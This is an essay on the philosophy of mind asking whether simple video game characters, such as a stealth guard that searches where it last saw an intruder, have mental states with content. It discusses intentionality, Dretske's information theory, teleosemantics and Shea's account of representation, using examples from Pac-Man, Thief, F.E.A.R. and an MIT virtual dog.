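# Do simple video game characters have mental states with content?

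## What the question asks

A non-player character, or NPC, is a video game character controlled by the program rather than by a player. Guards are a common example. Suppose an intruder, controlled by the player, creeps into a warehouse. A patrolling guard sees him, then loses sight of him when he ducks behind some crates. While the guard is crossing the floor, the intruder crawls out the far side and leaves through a window. The guard still walks to the crates and searches there. Most people watching would say it does this because it thinks he is still behind them.

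When a guard in a video game "sees" an intruder, the program has run a check and stored the intruder's location in the guard's controller, the part of the program that decides what the guard does. If the guard later goes to some crates where it last saw the intruder, it does so because of that stored record. The record does roughly the job that a belief would do in a human guard. The question is whether the record is about the intruder in the way a human guard's belief would be, and whether the character therefore has a mental state, however slight. Theories in the philosophy of mind give different answers.

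The way people talk about video game characters does not settle whether the characters have mental states with content. In *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*, Tomasik discusses the Hammer Bros. of *Super Mario Bros.*, enemies that turn to face the player's character, Mario, and eventually chase him. Tomasik credits them with beliefs about where Mario is and the goal of hitting him with hammers. But a player who says the same thing may not mean it literally. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, a paper on language models, calls such attributions "ironic" when the speaker does not intend them literally, as with the characters of a novel or a narrative video game. Someone who says her boss is worried about the sales figures, by contrast, means it literally. The question here is whether attributing a mental state to the guard in that literal sense could be true.

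### The vocabulary of aboutness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines intentionality, or aboutness, as the power of a mental state to be about something, to represent it or to stand for it. For example, someone wondering about rents in San Francisco has a thought about San Francisco. If the guard's record has intentionality, it is about the intruder and the spot behind the crates. The word has its root in the Latin *tendere*, from the idea that a mind is aimed at things as an archer aims a bow. Having intentionality is different from doing something on purpose, and hopes, fears and memories have it as much as intentions do.

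A state can be about something that doesn't exist, which makes aboutness unlike a relation such as kissing, where both people must exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, and explorers longed for El Dorado. Similarly, if the program deleted the intruder from the game at the moment he ducked, the guard would still search for him.

The content of a state is what it represents as true. If two people waiting outside a shop both think it is shut, they have separate thoughts with the same content. The obvious candidate for the content of the guard's record is that the intruder is behind the crates. A content's vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries it. The vehicle for a notice on the shop door is ink on card, and for the guard's record it is a variable stored as a few numbers in the computer's memory.

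A theory of content has to explain what connects a vehicle to its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Ava, who believes that the French politician Lionel Jospin is a Socialist, though she may never have met him. Her belief is a state inside her, but it would not be that belief unless it were connected in some way to Jospin, who is somewhere else. The numbers in the guard's memory raise the same puzzle. Nothing in the numbers themselves connects them with an intruder rather than, say, a price or a date. Something else has to make the connection, and theories of content differ on what it is.

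A state misrepresents when it represents something as being so when it is not. For example, a man is sure that his keys are in his coat when they are on the kitchen table. The guard's record of the intruder stays in place after the intruder has left through the window. Philosophers care about such errors because they seem to distinguish representing something from merely correlating with it. In the standard example, smoke occurs only where there is fire, so it cannot be wrong about fire, whereas a person can shout "fire" where there is none. Philosophers therefore often use the principle that a device represents something only if it could also misrepresent it.

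The guard is a weaker example of misrepresentation than he first seems. If the content of his record is that the intruder is behind the crates, the record is false once the intruder has left. If the content is only that the guard last saw the intruder there, the record stays true and the guard has made no mistake. His pointless walk fits either reading fairly well, so we have to settle the content before we can say whether he misrepresents anything.

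The last pair of terms is original and derived intentionality. A road sign with a picture of a deer is about deer because people made it and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A driver's thought that there may be deer ahead has original intentionality, because it does not seem to need anyone to interpret it. In the guard's case, the programmer may have named the variable "last known position", and that name has derived intentionality if anything does. It is harder to say whether the record also has original intentionality, that is, whether it would still be about the intruder if everyone who understood the code had died and the program ran on. Some philosophers reject the terms of this question. Daniel Dennett denies that there is a sharp line between original and derived intentionality, because he thinks natural selection produced the original kind too.

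### Brentano's thesis

Aboutness, or intentionality, is central to this debate because of Franz Brentano, who introduced it to modern philosophy in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874). Brentano argued that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object, such as the thing loved in love or the thing affirmed or denied in judgement. He added, "No physical phenomenon exhibits anything like it." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes the passage, states the resulting thesis as the claim that all and only mental states have intentionality.

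Some mental states, such as pains and free-floating moods, may not be about anything, but that matters little for the guard. The claim that only mental states are about things matters more, because if it is true, anyone who shows that the guard's record is about the intruder has shown that the guard has a mental state.

Being about something is not enough to make a thing mental, because sentences are about things and are not mental. The usual reply is that sentences have only derived intentionality. Hegarty (2021), in *A Dilemma for Naturalistic Theories of Intentionality*, therefore states a stricter thesis, that a state is mental if and only if its representational content is underived. On that version, the dispute over the guard depends on whether the record has any content that does not come from programmers and players.

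Many philosophers who want to fit the mind into the physical world still reject the "only", arguing that some mindless things have a degree of original aboutness. Fred Dretske gives the examples of a fuel gauge, which carries information about the fuel in the tank, and a compass, which carries information about the direction of the North Pole. If Dretske is right, the guard's record could be about the intruder even if the guard has no mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, Brentano conceived of intentionality primarily as a feature of conscious life. He would therefore probably have resisted the use of his thesis to argue that an unconscious program has a mental state.

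### Four questions that run together

Even if the record is about the intruder, a further argument is needed to show that the guard believes something, another to show that it feels something, and another to show that hurting it would be wrong.

*Does the record represent anything?* Two people can both say yes and mean different things. Piccinini (2023), in *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality*, defends the view that intentional states are internal representations with suitable roles and contents, of the kind that neuroscientists study in brains. In her reply to the post, Angela Mendelovici says that explaining this kind of representation is one of the "easy" problems. The "hard" one, for her, is to explain the aboutness that people notice in ordinary life, when they think that 2+2=4 or see a blue cup. She allows that this aboutness may turn out to be the same thing as the representation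 neuroscientists study, but she wants an argument for it. She does not accept the possibility of misrepresentation as enough, since she thinks it can occur without intentionality. A programmer who says that the guard's variable represents the intruder's position is surely right in an engineer's sense of the word, but philosophers dispute whether the variable also represents in the sense that thoughts do.

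*Is the record a belief?* Beliefs are one kind of state with content, and desires are another. Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list shows the difference. A shopper fills a basket from a list, while a detective follows and writes down what goes into the basket. The two lists may be identical, but if list and basket disagree, the shopper should change the basket and the detective should change the list. Beliefs are like the detective's list, because they are supposed to fit the world, and desires are like the shopper's. The guard's record is like the detective's list, since the controller overwrites it when the guard sees the intruder somewhere else. But the needle of a fuel gauge also moves to fit the fuel level, and few people would say the gauge believes the tank is half full. A belief seems to require something more, perhaps a desire that the belief works with or some ability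 to make inferences.

*Is the guard conscious?* A state is conscious, in the sense that matters here, if there is something it is like to be in it. Sensing does not obviously require consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness and Intentionality* (2002) notes that people in dreamless sleep sense and adjust the position of their limbs, though this presumably feels like nothing to them. It adds that plants and simple artifacts can be said to sense things in the same way. So a guard might detect an intruder, and perhaps even have a belief about him, without any experience. This conclusion assumes that aboutness and consciousness are independent. Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, report that philosophers in recent decades have widely assumed this, but that several now deny it. Anyone who denies it must take a view on consciousness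 to answer the question about representation.

A guard could have a belief without mattering morally. Tomasik thinks that NPCs do matter, by a tiny amount, but does not treat having beliefs as enough. It is natural to describe search engines and the software that shares work among servers in terms of what they know and are trying to achieve, but it does not obviously follow that anyone should care about them for their own sake. Tomasik gives more weight to learning from reward and to representing experiences as good or bad. Shevlin notes that people see a close connection between moral status and consciousness.

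Representation and belief are the subject here. Consciousness and moral standing come in only where an argument about representation or belief needs them.

### Why a readable program makes a good test

Arguments about what goes on in brains soon reach questions that nobody can yet answer. Jonathan Edwards, commenting on Piccinini's post, objected that researchers have no idea how the contents of separate brain signals combine. Piccinini had already told him that neuroscientists have decent methods for assigning content to the activity of neurons. A future discovery might show which of them is closer to the truth.

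There is no such discovery to wait for with the guard. Tomasik points to the published source code of *Doom 3*, a shooting game, in which one file contains the routines that make enemies kick obstacles aside, turn to face an opponent and move into position to attack. A reader can go through code like this line by line, run it, halt it while the guard is on the way to the crates, and inspect the stored record. Two people who have done all that would agree about the mechanism but might still disagree about whether the guard believes anything. They might disagree about other facts, such as what the programmer wrote the code for or whether running it involves any experience. Or they might agree on all those facts but differ over which of them a belief requires.

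Shevlin argues that a complete description of a language model's algorithm does not make talk of its mental states superfluous. The same reply could be given to people who think the guard has no mental states because its code is just a handful of rules. Shevlin draws on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that almost any information-processing system can be described at three levels: its purpose, the procedure it uses to achieve that purpose, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. For the guard, these would be finding the intruder, storing the intruder's last position and going there, and currents in a chip. A description at one level does not compete with a description at another, and Shevlin sees no reason why a full account of the procedure should rule out a psychological description; if it did, a complete neuroscience would prove that people have no beliefs.

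I find no gap in that reply, but it only removes an objection.

Shevlin grants that a case for mental states in a machine would also need a theory of content and an argument that the machine satisfies it. A case for mental states in the guard would need both as well.

We also have reason to distrust the feeling itself. Tomasik observes that people tend to stop seeing a mind in a system once they understand how it works, as when vivisectionists cut open animals without anaesthetic because they took them to be just machines. People can also make the opposite error, since a large and tangled program can seem mysterious enough to have a mind. *Doom 3* has about 601,000 lines of code, only a small fraction of which would concern its characters' behaviour, and Tomasik warns against mistaking a program's size for sophistication. The guard is simple enough to understand fully, so neither those who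 think it has mental states nor those who deny it can appeal to something unexplained in how it works.

Few philosophers have written about game characters directly, so the main answers come from general theories of mind. Tracking theorists such as Dretske and Ruth Millikan hold that a state gets its content from what it is linked to in the world or from its function. On this view, a record that tracks an intruder and guides a search for him may well have content. Others think that a system already has a simple mind if some of its states work together as beliefs and desires do, whatever the system is made of. Dennett holds that the guard has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires is a good way to predict what it will do. John Searle and others reply that a program's meaning comes from the people who write it and use it. Those who think that a state's being about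 something depends on consciousness conclude that an unconscious guard's record is not about anything in its own right, because, as Woodward argues, causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another.

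## How game characters sense, remember and plan

Each of these theories has to be applied to an actual program, and game programs differ greatly in how much information they store about the player. A ghost in *Pac-Man* stores none. A soldier in the shooting game *F.E.A.R.* stores time-stamped records and uses them to plan. One research system kept a running estimate of all the places where a hidden sheep might be. The guard in the warehouse stores more than the ghost but less than the soldier.

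### A ghost that never loses the player

In *Pac-Man* (1980) the player steers Pac-Man, a yellow disc, round a maze while four ghosts chase him. The program divides the maze into tiles. When the red ghost is chasing and comes to a junction, the program looks up Pac-Man's tile, calculates the straight-line distance to it from each tile the ghost could enter next, and sends the ghost to the closest one. If Pac-Man is at (10, 4) and the ghost can go to either (5, 4) or (6, 5), it goes to (6, 5), because that tile is about 4.1 tiles from him and (5, 4) is 5 tiles away.

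The pink ghost follows the same rule but targets a tile a little way ahead of Pac-Man in the direction he is facing. As a result, it tends to cut him off, which makes it seem cleverer.

Pac-Man cannot hide from either ghost, since walls do not block the lookup. Between junctions the program stores where a ghost is, which way it is heading and whether it is currently chasing, but nothing about where Pac-Man was a moment ago. So a ghost, unlike the guard at the crates, cannot use Pac-Man's earlier position to decide where to go.

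### Guards that can miss things

Enemies like these would not work in a game about sneaking. In *Thief: The Dark Project* (1998), the player is a burglar who has to get past guards unnoticed. According to the trade site Game Developer, lead programmer Tom Leonard wrote the guards' AI. The guards have cones of vision and can hear, as Thompson explains in *The Sensory Systems of Guards in the Game*.

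A cone of vision is the region in front of a guard in which it can notice the player. *Examining the Essential Building Blocks of Stealth Play* (Khatib, 2014) describes how stealth games test whether a guard sees the player. The program casts a ray, an invisible straight line, from the guard towards the actual location of the player's character. If a wall interrupts the ray, the guard does not see the character. The guard hears noise within a certain radius.

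Guards in these games also have degrees of alertness. One faint noise may make a guard mutter, and several may start a search. *The Dark Mod*, a free game in the style of *Thief*, lets level designers adjust these responses by hand. The Dark Mod Wiki's *AI stats* lists the settings, which include percentages for how sharp a character's sight and touch are, the quietest sound it can hear, in decibels, and a series of numbered alert states. The wiki puts the human threshold of hearing at around 20 decibels, a barely heard whisper.

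Suppose, with invented numbers, that each footstep adds 4 to a guard's alertness, that alertness falls by 1 a second, and that the guard starts searching when it reaches 10. Three footsteps within a second raise it to at least 11, so the guard searches. Three footsteps spread evenly over a minute don't trigger a search, because alertness returns to zero before each new one. A single number can therefore store some information about the recent past. It doesn't record where the noise came from, so a guard that is going to investigate must also store a location.

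Even stupid enemies can take a lot of work to program, as in Blendo Games' comic stealth game *Skin Deep* (2025). The developers wanted enemies that were "lovably dim" but whose actions players could predict. The studio used the engine behind *Doom 3*, which already had routines for finding paths and switching between behaviours, but it had to add suspicion, investigation, and the ability to see and smell disturbances. Most of this relies on "Interest Points", which determine what the enemies sense and investigate.

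### The guard's search, second by second

Now suppose the warehouse guard has a cone of vision and a record of where it last saw the intruder. The numbers here are invented. The floor is a grid of tiles, the space behind the crates is tile (12, 7), and the guard starts at (2, 7) and walks one tile a second.

The record has two parts, a tile and a confidence between 0 and 1. Whenever the guard sees the intruder, the controller writes the intruder's tile into the record and sets the confidence to 1.0. It subtracts 0.05 from the confidence for every second without a sighting. The guard keeps walking towards the tile in the record unless the confidence drops below 0.3.

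The intruder ducks behind the crates at second 0. A second later he starts to crawl away, with the crates between him and the guard, and by second 9 he is outside the window at (20, 3). The table compares the guard's record with the game state, the program's master record of where everything is.

| Second | Intruder's tile in the game state | Tile in the guard's record | Confidence | Guard's own tile |
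|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (12, 7) | (12, 7) | 1.00 | (2, 7) |
| 1 | (12, 7) | (12, 7) | 0.95 | (3, 7) |
| 5 | (16, 5) | (12, 7) | 0.75 | (7, 7) |
| 9 | (20, 3) | (12, 7) | 0.55 | (11, 7) |
| 10 | (20, 3) | (12, 7) | 0.50 | (12, 7) |

The two tiles match until the intruder starts to crawl. After that, the program as a whole still has his true position, but the guard's controller does not use it, so the guard keeps walking to the place he has left. At second 10 it arrives and searches an empty tile. The controller then deletes the record, and the guard returns to its patrol.

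The confidence value affects what the guard does only on long walks. If a guard started twenty tiles away, its confidence would fall to 0.25 after fifteen seconds, and it would give up with five tiles still to go.

### A soldier with a memory and a planner

In *F.E.A.R.* (2005), the player fights squads of soldiers that take cover, search rooms and dive through windows. Jeff Orkin, who worked on the game's AI at the studio Monolith, described it in two papers. *Agent Architecture Considerations for Real-Time Planning in Games* (Orkin 2005) covers the soldiers' memory. Each soldier has several sensors. Some wait for an event, such as a noise or a wound, while others check the surroundings at intervals. One of these looks for places to take cover three times a second. A sensor stores what it finds in the soldier's working memory as a record with sixteen slots, including position, direction,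 the object concerned and the time of the last update. There are ten kinds of record, including characters, disturbances, tasks and desires.

Each slot can also have a confidence from 0.0 to 1.0, but the word is misleading. In a record of an enemy, the confidence attached to what the soldier senses measures how visible the enemy is. In a record of a cover position, the confidence attached to the position measures how near it is, and in a record of a desire, how strong the urge is. Someone who found the value 0.9 in a soldier's memory could not tell from the variable's name what it measured. They would have to check which sensor wrote it and how the planner used it.

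The guard's number falls with time, but Orkin does not say that these numbers do. Old records stay until some part of the program removes them. For example, the record of a noise stays until the soldier has gone to investigate. Orkin suggests that giving every record an expiry time might have been safer.

The planner uses all this to select the soldiers' actions. Many game characters run on a finite state machine, a set of states such as patrolling, searching and attacking, with rules for moving between them that a programmer has written in advance. The soldiers have one too, but it does little more than move them around and play animations. As Orkin (2006) explains in *Three States and a Plan*, the programmer gives each character goals and actions, and the planner searches for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the character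 can do it, and effects, which become true afterwards. The idea comes from STRIPS, a planning system that researchers at Stanford developed in 1970.

Orkin's earlier paper works through an example in which a soldier has the goal of killing an enemy. The planner starts from the goal, which requires "target is dead" to be true, and looks for actions that would make it true. It finds two, attacking and attacking from cover. Both need a loaded gun, which the soldier has. Attacking from cover also requires the soldier to be at a cover position, and the action of going to one would take care of that. So there are two possible plans:

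- Attack, at a cost of 5.0.
- Go to cover (1.0), then attack from cover (1.0), at a total cost of 2.0.

The planner chooses the plan with the lower total cost, so the soldier takes cover before firing. If every action had cost 1.0, attacking in the open would have totaled 1.0 and taking cover first 2.0, so the planner would have chosen to attack in the open. Orkin raised the cost of the plain attack because he wanted the soldiers to look intelligent. When there is no cover to go to, the soldier can still attack in the open.

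The search method is called A*, and games mostly use it to find a route across a map. Here it searches through possible states of the world, with actions leading from one state to another. To keep the search fast, Orkin had the planner represent the world as a small, fixed list of items, such as whether the target is dead and whether the weapon is loaded. All of them concern the soldier doing the planning. The list can hold only one target at a time. Another part of the program picks the target, and the planner does not use the target's identity.

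Characters with the same goals can behave very differently. Orkin describes putting a soldier, an assassin and a rat into the same warehouse, each with only the goals of patrolling and killing the enemy. The soldier patrols until it sees the player and then shoots. The assassin clings to a wall, then jumps down to attack with its fists. The rat has no actions for attacking, so the planner can never find a way for it to kill anyone, and it only patrols. The rat has the goal of killing the player in the same sense as the soldier does, but an observer couldn't tell this from its behaviour.

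The soldiers can also change their plans. In one of Orkin's examples, a soldier is running to attack the player with a melee weapon when the player slams an office door and holds it shut with his body. With the route blocked, the soldier's plan fails, and he makes a new plan to kick the door. When the door stays shut, the program records in working memory that it is blocked. The next time the soldier needs a route to the player, the route-finder uses that record and sends him round the side of the building and in through a window. If the player had stepped away from the door in the meantime, the record would presumably have been out of date, and the soldier would have taken the longer route unnecessarily.

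### A dog that looks for a sheep

The guard's record has a serious limitation, which is that it contains only one place. When the guard finds nobody behind the crates, the controller has nothing to suggest where to look next. Isla and Blumberg's *Object Persistence for Synthetic Creatures*, a paper from 2002, describes a virtual terrier called Duncan that could do better. Duncan was a research project at the MIT Media Lab, but the work had some influence on commercial games. It ran on a system called C4, which Orkin later used as a model for the soldiers in *F.E.A.R.*

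Duncan's program covers the ground with a grid of hexagonal cells. Each cell holds the probability that a particular object, such as a sheep, is currently there. When Duncan sees the sheep, its cell goes to 1 and all the others go to 0. At each time step without a sighting, every cell divides a fraction of its probability equally among its six neighbours. If the fraction is 0.3, the first step takes the sheep's cell from 1 to 0.7 and each neighbour from 0 to 0.05. If the sheep was moving when Duncan last saw it, the program can spread more of the probability in that direction.

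The program also updates the map when Duncan sees a cell with no sheep in it. It sets that cell's probability to zero, then divides all the remaining probabilities by 1 minus the amount removed, so that they add up to 1 again.

Suppose the warehouse guard had a map like this with four hiding places: the crates, a van, a stairwell and an office. Each starts with a probability of 0.25. The guard looks behind the crates and finds nobody, so the probability for the crates drops to 0, and each of the others rises to 0.25 divided by 0.75, which is 1/3. If the van is empty too, the probabilities for the stairwell and the office each rise to 1/2, so the guard's estimate for the stairwell has doubled without the guard going near it.

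The starting numbers need not be equal. If the crates had started at 0.7 and the other three at 0.1 each, finding the space behind the crates empty would still have left the others at 1/3 each, but it would have removed 0.7 from the map rather than 0.25. Isla and Blumberg use the amount removed as a measure of how confused Duncan should be. They measure surprise separately, when the object turns up somewhere unlikely. In their experiments, both measures only changed Duncan's facial expression.

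The map produced some convincing searches. In one test, the experimenters called Duncan away and moved the sheep behind the nearer of two walls while his back was turned. When told to approach the sheep, he went straight to that wall. They called him away again and moved the sheep behind the other wall. This time he looked behind the first wall, came out, scanned the scene and then went to the second. Duncan could only approach the sheep or the shepherd, a character that the user controlled. He searched without a programmed search behaviour because approaching the sheep meant heading for whichever cell currently had the highest probability.

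In another test, Duncan watched a sheep go behind a long wall with a gap in the middle. A second sheep then appeared at the far end, at about the time the first would have come out. Duncan had been watching the gap and had not seen the first sheep cross it, so the map gave zero probability to that sheep being beyond the gap. The program therefore could not match the new sighting to the first sheep and created a record for a second animal. When told to approach the nearest sheep, Duncan looked behind the left part of the wall, where the first one had disappeared.

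### A creature that learns from its owner

The rules for using Duncan's map stay the same even though the map changes all the time. In *Black & White* (2001), the player is a god who raises a giant animal, and the animal's tastes depend on how the player treats it. The player can stroke it after it does something good and slap it after something bad. Richard Evans, who wrote the animal's AI, had the program store these lessons and sort them into a decision tree, a series of questions that lead to a prediction.

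Suppose the creature eats a sheep and gets feedback of +0.6, eats a cow and gets +0.8, and then eats two villagers, one large and one small, and gets −1.0 each time. The program looks for a property that separates the good results from the bad ones, and finds that whether the food was human does this but size does not. The next time the creature is hungry, it will leave villagers alone, including ones it has never met. If another player had rewarded it for eating villagers, the same code would have taught it to eat them.

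So the developers could read every line of the program and still not know what a given player's creature would eat. They would need to look at what it had stored. (Characters run by language models take this much further, because their training shapes most of what they do.)

### Characters that only appear to sense

Players cannot reliably tell these designs apart by watching. Orkin acknowledges that much of what players admired in *F.E.A.R.* was an illusion. Soldiers taking the only available route to cover sometimes seem to flank the player. The last survivor of a squad calls for reinforcements. The call does not bring any, but the player soon meets more soldiers further on in the level and assumes that they came in response. The program chose the soldiers' dialogue after it had selected their actions, but one player was impressed that they gave each other orders and then obeyed them.

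Many characters are closer to the *Pac-Man* ghost than they look. A guard could turn its head, shout "Over there!" and run to the window because the controller had read the intruder's position from the game state. The code would show the difference. A guard that reads the game state directly needs only one line:

```
destination = intruder.position
```

A guard that senses needs something more like this:

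```
if can_see(guard, intruder):
    record = intruder.position
destination = record
```

Both versions contain `intruder.position`, so it is not enough to check whether the program ever looks up the intruder's location. Even the sight test depends on it, because the ray that Khatib describes goes towards the target's actual location. The program already stores that location, and the test determines whether the guard can use it. An article on Game Developer likewise says that in games of tag, developers deliberately hide information to avoid giving computer-controlled characters an unfair advantage, so a character generally may not know the position of someone behind an obstacle. The article uses the term "belief state" for the set of all situations still possible from the character's point of view. Duncan's map is like this, with a probability for each possibility.

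With this arrangement, Thompson points out, developers have to fake the effects of smoke and light, because the engine can still "see" the player through them. A cloud of smoke may hide the player from a human observer, but it doesn't stop the ray, so the guard will see through it unless a programmer writes a rule to prevent it.

Duncan's eyesight is closer to real sight. His program draws the scene from the position of his left eye, with each object in its own colour, and finds the sheep by searching the picture for the right colour. A sheep completely hidden by a wall doesn't appear in the picture, so the program can't find it. The colours still give Duncan a lot of help, since he never has to recognise a sheep by its shape.

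A reader can find out what information a character uses by starting at the line of code that sets its destination and tracing the value back to its source. If every route from an intruder's true position to that value passes through a test that can fail, such as a ray that a wall can block, the character can lose track of him. If any route avoids the test, the character may have information that it did not sense. The documentation for *Sensory Models* in CryEngine, a commercial game engine, describes sensors as an enemy's only interface with the outside world, but it also covers a general signalling mechanism that by its own account is not strictly a sensor. In *The Dark Mod*, a level designer's script can raise a character's alertness without giving the character anything to see or hear.

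The names in the code can also be misleading, since some of the "sensors" in *F.E.A.R.* are not much like eyes or ears. One works out whether a path is free of danger, and another collects invisible markers that level designers placed to show where soldiers can take cover.

Another way to check is to pause the game and change one value at a time. Suppose a programmer pauses the game at second 5, changes the tile in the warehouse guard's record to (3, 15) and lets the game run on. The guard turns round and walks to (3, 15), where the intruder has never been. If she leaves the record alone and moves the intruder to another place out of the guard's sight, the guard carries on to the crates. A guard that reads the game state directly would have no record to edit, and it would change course as soon as the programmer moved the intruder.

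## The view that the record has content because of what it tracks and does

Tracking theorists hold that the record is about the intruder because of both what causes it and how the guard uses it. Controlling where the guard walks would not be enough, since a tap controls the flow of water without being about water. But the record also normally holds (12, 7) because the intruder was at (12, 7), and the guard uses it to get to him. While the intruder is out of sight, the stored numbers guide the guard as seeing him otherwise would.

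Philosophers have developed this view with different conditions for content. They were writing about bees, rats, frogs and people, so the verdicts on the guard are extensions of their theories rather than their own conclusions. The claim that the record has content is also fairly modest. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) covers unconscious processing, such as the adjustments that keep a pedestrian from bumping into people, and leaves beliefs and desires aside. By its standards, the guard's record could have content even if the guard had no beliefs.

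### Old information and false information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts with signals. A ringing phone carries the information that someone has dialled its number, because it would not have rung otherwise. If the phone next door happened to ring at the same moments by sheer coincidence, it would carry no information about who was dialling this one. Dretske states the condition in terms of probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* when:

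P(*s* is *F*, given *r* and *k*) = 1, and P(*s* is *F*, given *k* alone) < 1

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. Suppose a guard knows that the intruder is in one of four hiding places, and it has already found two of them empty. Finding the third empty gives it the information that the intruder is in the fourth. A guard that had not searched the first two would learn only that the intruder is not in the third.

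One of Dretske's reasons for requiring a probability of 1, rather than, say, 0.9, is that information should survive copying. Suppose one guard passes its record to a second, which passes it to a third, and each copy is right with a probability of 0.91. If the errors are independent, the third guard's record matches the original with a probability of about 0.83. With a threshold of 0.9, each copy would carry the information from the record before it, but the third guard's record would not carry the information from the first.

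Suppes, in *Probability and information*, argues that requiring a probability of 1 is too strict, and few real signals seem to meet that standard. Dretske answers this kind of worry by saying that we hold some conditions fixed when we ask what information a signal carries. For example, the spring in a voltmeter could weaken, but people who read the meter ignore that possibility. For the guard, we can likewise assume that the code has no bugs and the memory works.

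On those assumptions, the record meets the condition at second 0. The controller writes (12, 7) only when it has detected the intruder at (12, 7), so he must be there. At second 1 the record no longer carries the information that he is there, because he could have moved, although he hasn't. Dretske holds that information must be true. By second 5 the intruder is at (16, 5), so the record cannot carry the information that he is at (12, 7).

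The record still carries information about the past. Because its confidence falls at a fixed rate, a record of (12, 7) with a confidence of 0.75 means that the intruder must have been at (12, 7) five seconds ago. Considered only as information, the record at second 5 is old but contains no mistake.

Dretske allows for mistakes by adding a role that the signal is supposed to play. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use blue ink to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless map-maker prints it over a field. Brains have no map-makers, so he thinks that learning gives their signals this role. A child who learns what birds are, with an adult correcting her, develops a structure in her brain that responds to the information that something is a bird. If she later calls an aeroplane a bird, the same structure has been active and she has misrepresented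 the aeroplane.

Whether the guard's record is false at second 10 therefore depends on whether it is supposed to carry information about where the intruder is or about where the guard last saw him. Dretske faces a similar question about a child learning the word "water", since everything she learns it from also contains oxygen atoms. He answers it by testing her with things like rust, which contain oxygen but aren't water. No such test is available for the guard, because whenever the controller writes the record, the intruder is where the guard sees him. The intruder's location and the place where the guard last saw him differ only later, while the guard is using the record.

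On some informational theories, a state is about whatever it has the highest statistical dependence with. *Informational Theories of Content and Mental* describes one such theory, by Chris Eliasmith. The guard's record depends perfectly on where the guard last saw the intruder and only loosely on where the intruder is now, so on this theory it would be about the last sighting and would presumably never be wrong. But Shea (2013) points out in *Naturalising Representational Content* that the strongest correlation is often a poor guide to content. An animal's internal alarm may correlate more closely with a pattern of shadow on its retina than with predators, but it is more plausibly about predators.

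Dretske would also have doubts about how the guard gets its information. He thinks recognising something involves extracting one piece of information from a richer supply and discarding the rest, as when someone looks at a bowl of fruit and notes only that it contains an apple. A computer that only passed along what it received would not recognise anything. The guard's controller copies a position that the program already has. Duncan, the virtual terrier, comes closer to recognising something, because his program starts with a picture of the whole scene and extracts the position of the sheep.

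### What the guard uses the record for

Ruth Millikan's theory, teleosemantics, gives more weight to how a system uses a signal. Shea's earlier paper explains it with the honeybee's dance. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees fly to a place that depends on the pattern of the dance. In the past, flying to that place helped the hive survive when there was nectar there. The dance therefore means that there is nectar there, and it is also an instruction to fly there.

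The guard's walking routine uses the record as the bees use the dance. The routine takes the guard to the stored tile. If the purpose is to catch the intruder, this normally works only when he is at that tile, so the content of the record is that the intruder is at (12, 7). By second 10 this is false because the record is out of date, just as a dance would be if a rival colony had emptied the flowers while the bee was flying home. If the record is also an instruction to go to (12, 7), the guard has carried out that instruction.

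This gives a clear answer about the empty tile, but only by assuming a purpose for the walk. It also applies a theory about natural selection to a program that did not evolve.

### A stored map and the level

Another suggestion is that a system represents its surroundings by storing something with the same structure. On a street map, the arrangement of the dots matches the arrangement of the places. Shea (2018) defines such a match as a function *f* that pairs each stored item with a thing in the world, so that a relation *V* holds between two stored items exactly when a relation *H* holds between the things paired with them:

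*V*(*a*, *b*) if and only if *H*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*))

In Duncan's grid, for example, each cell *a* corresponds to a patch of ground *f*(*a*), and the program lists two cells as neighbours exactly when their patches touch.

Matches like this are far too easy to find. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher up than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so one can define a relation between the calls that matches the relative heights of the predators. The monkeys don't use this relation, and their calls aren't about height. Shea therefore also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to the relation between the stored items, and that the relation in the world matter for what the system does.

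Shea thinks rats meet both conditions. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. Before the rat moves, these cells can fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes. On the model he discusses, the rat chooses the sequence that reaches the goal soonest and follows that route. This works because the links between the cells match the distances between the places.

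Duncan's program meets the conditions too. It spreads the sheep's probability from each cell to its neighbours, which is useful because a sheep can only walk to adjacent ground. If a programmer shuffled the list of neighbours, the program would still run, but Duncan would look for the sheep in places where it was unlikely to be.

The guard's record is only a pair of numbers, so it isn't a map by itself. But the controller needs a way to get from (2, 7) to (12, 7). If it uses a stored grid of the warehouse, the record works like a pin in that grid. The match between the grid and the floor then explains why the pin marks the space behind the crates and not the stairwell. It doesn't determine whether the pin marks where the intruder is or where the guard last saw him, since people use pins on maps for both. Structural resemblance therefore can't settle the case of the empty tile without a theory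 of use.

The grid must also be separate from the level. If the program uses the same data to plan the guard's route and to decide where the walls are, the grid has nothing else to resemble. The *F.E.A.R.* soldier's record of a blocked door is a better case, because the door may have been unblocked since the program stored the record.

### Which link explains the guard's success

Shea combines these ideas. He starts with what a system does reliably and asks how its internal parts make that possible. He calls an outcome a *task function* of a system if it meets two conditions:

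- The system produces the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- The outcome has the right kind of history. Either someone designed the system to produce it, or the system produces it now because of natural selection, learning or its contribution to keeping an organism alive.

Shea's example is a toy robot that drives along a line and stops at a power source. It has one internal value that correlates with its position and another that stands for the target. It subtracts one from the other to set the speed of its wheels. If noise changes the position value, the robot stops in the wrong place, and we can explain the failure by saying it misrepresented its position.

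The guard works in much the same way. It can detect an intruder by sight or sound and reach him from different parts of the warehouse and around obstacles. A designer presumably gave it the job of catching him. So catching the intruder could be a task function of the guard, and we can ask what role, if any, the record plays in the guard's success.

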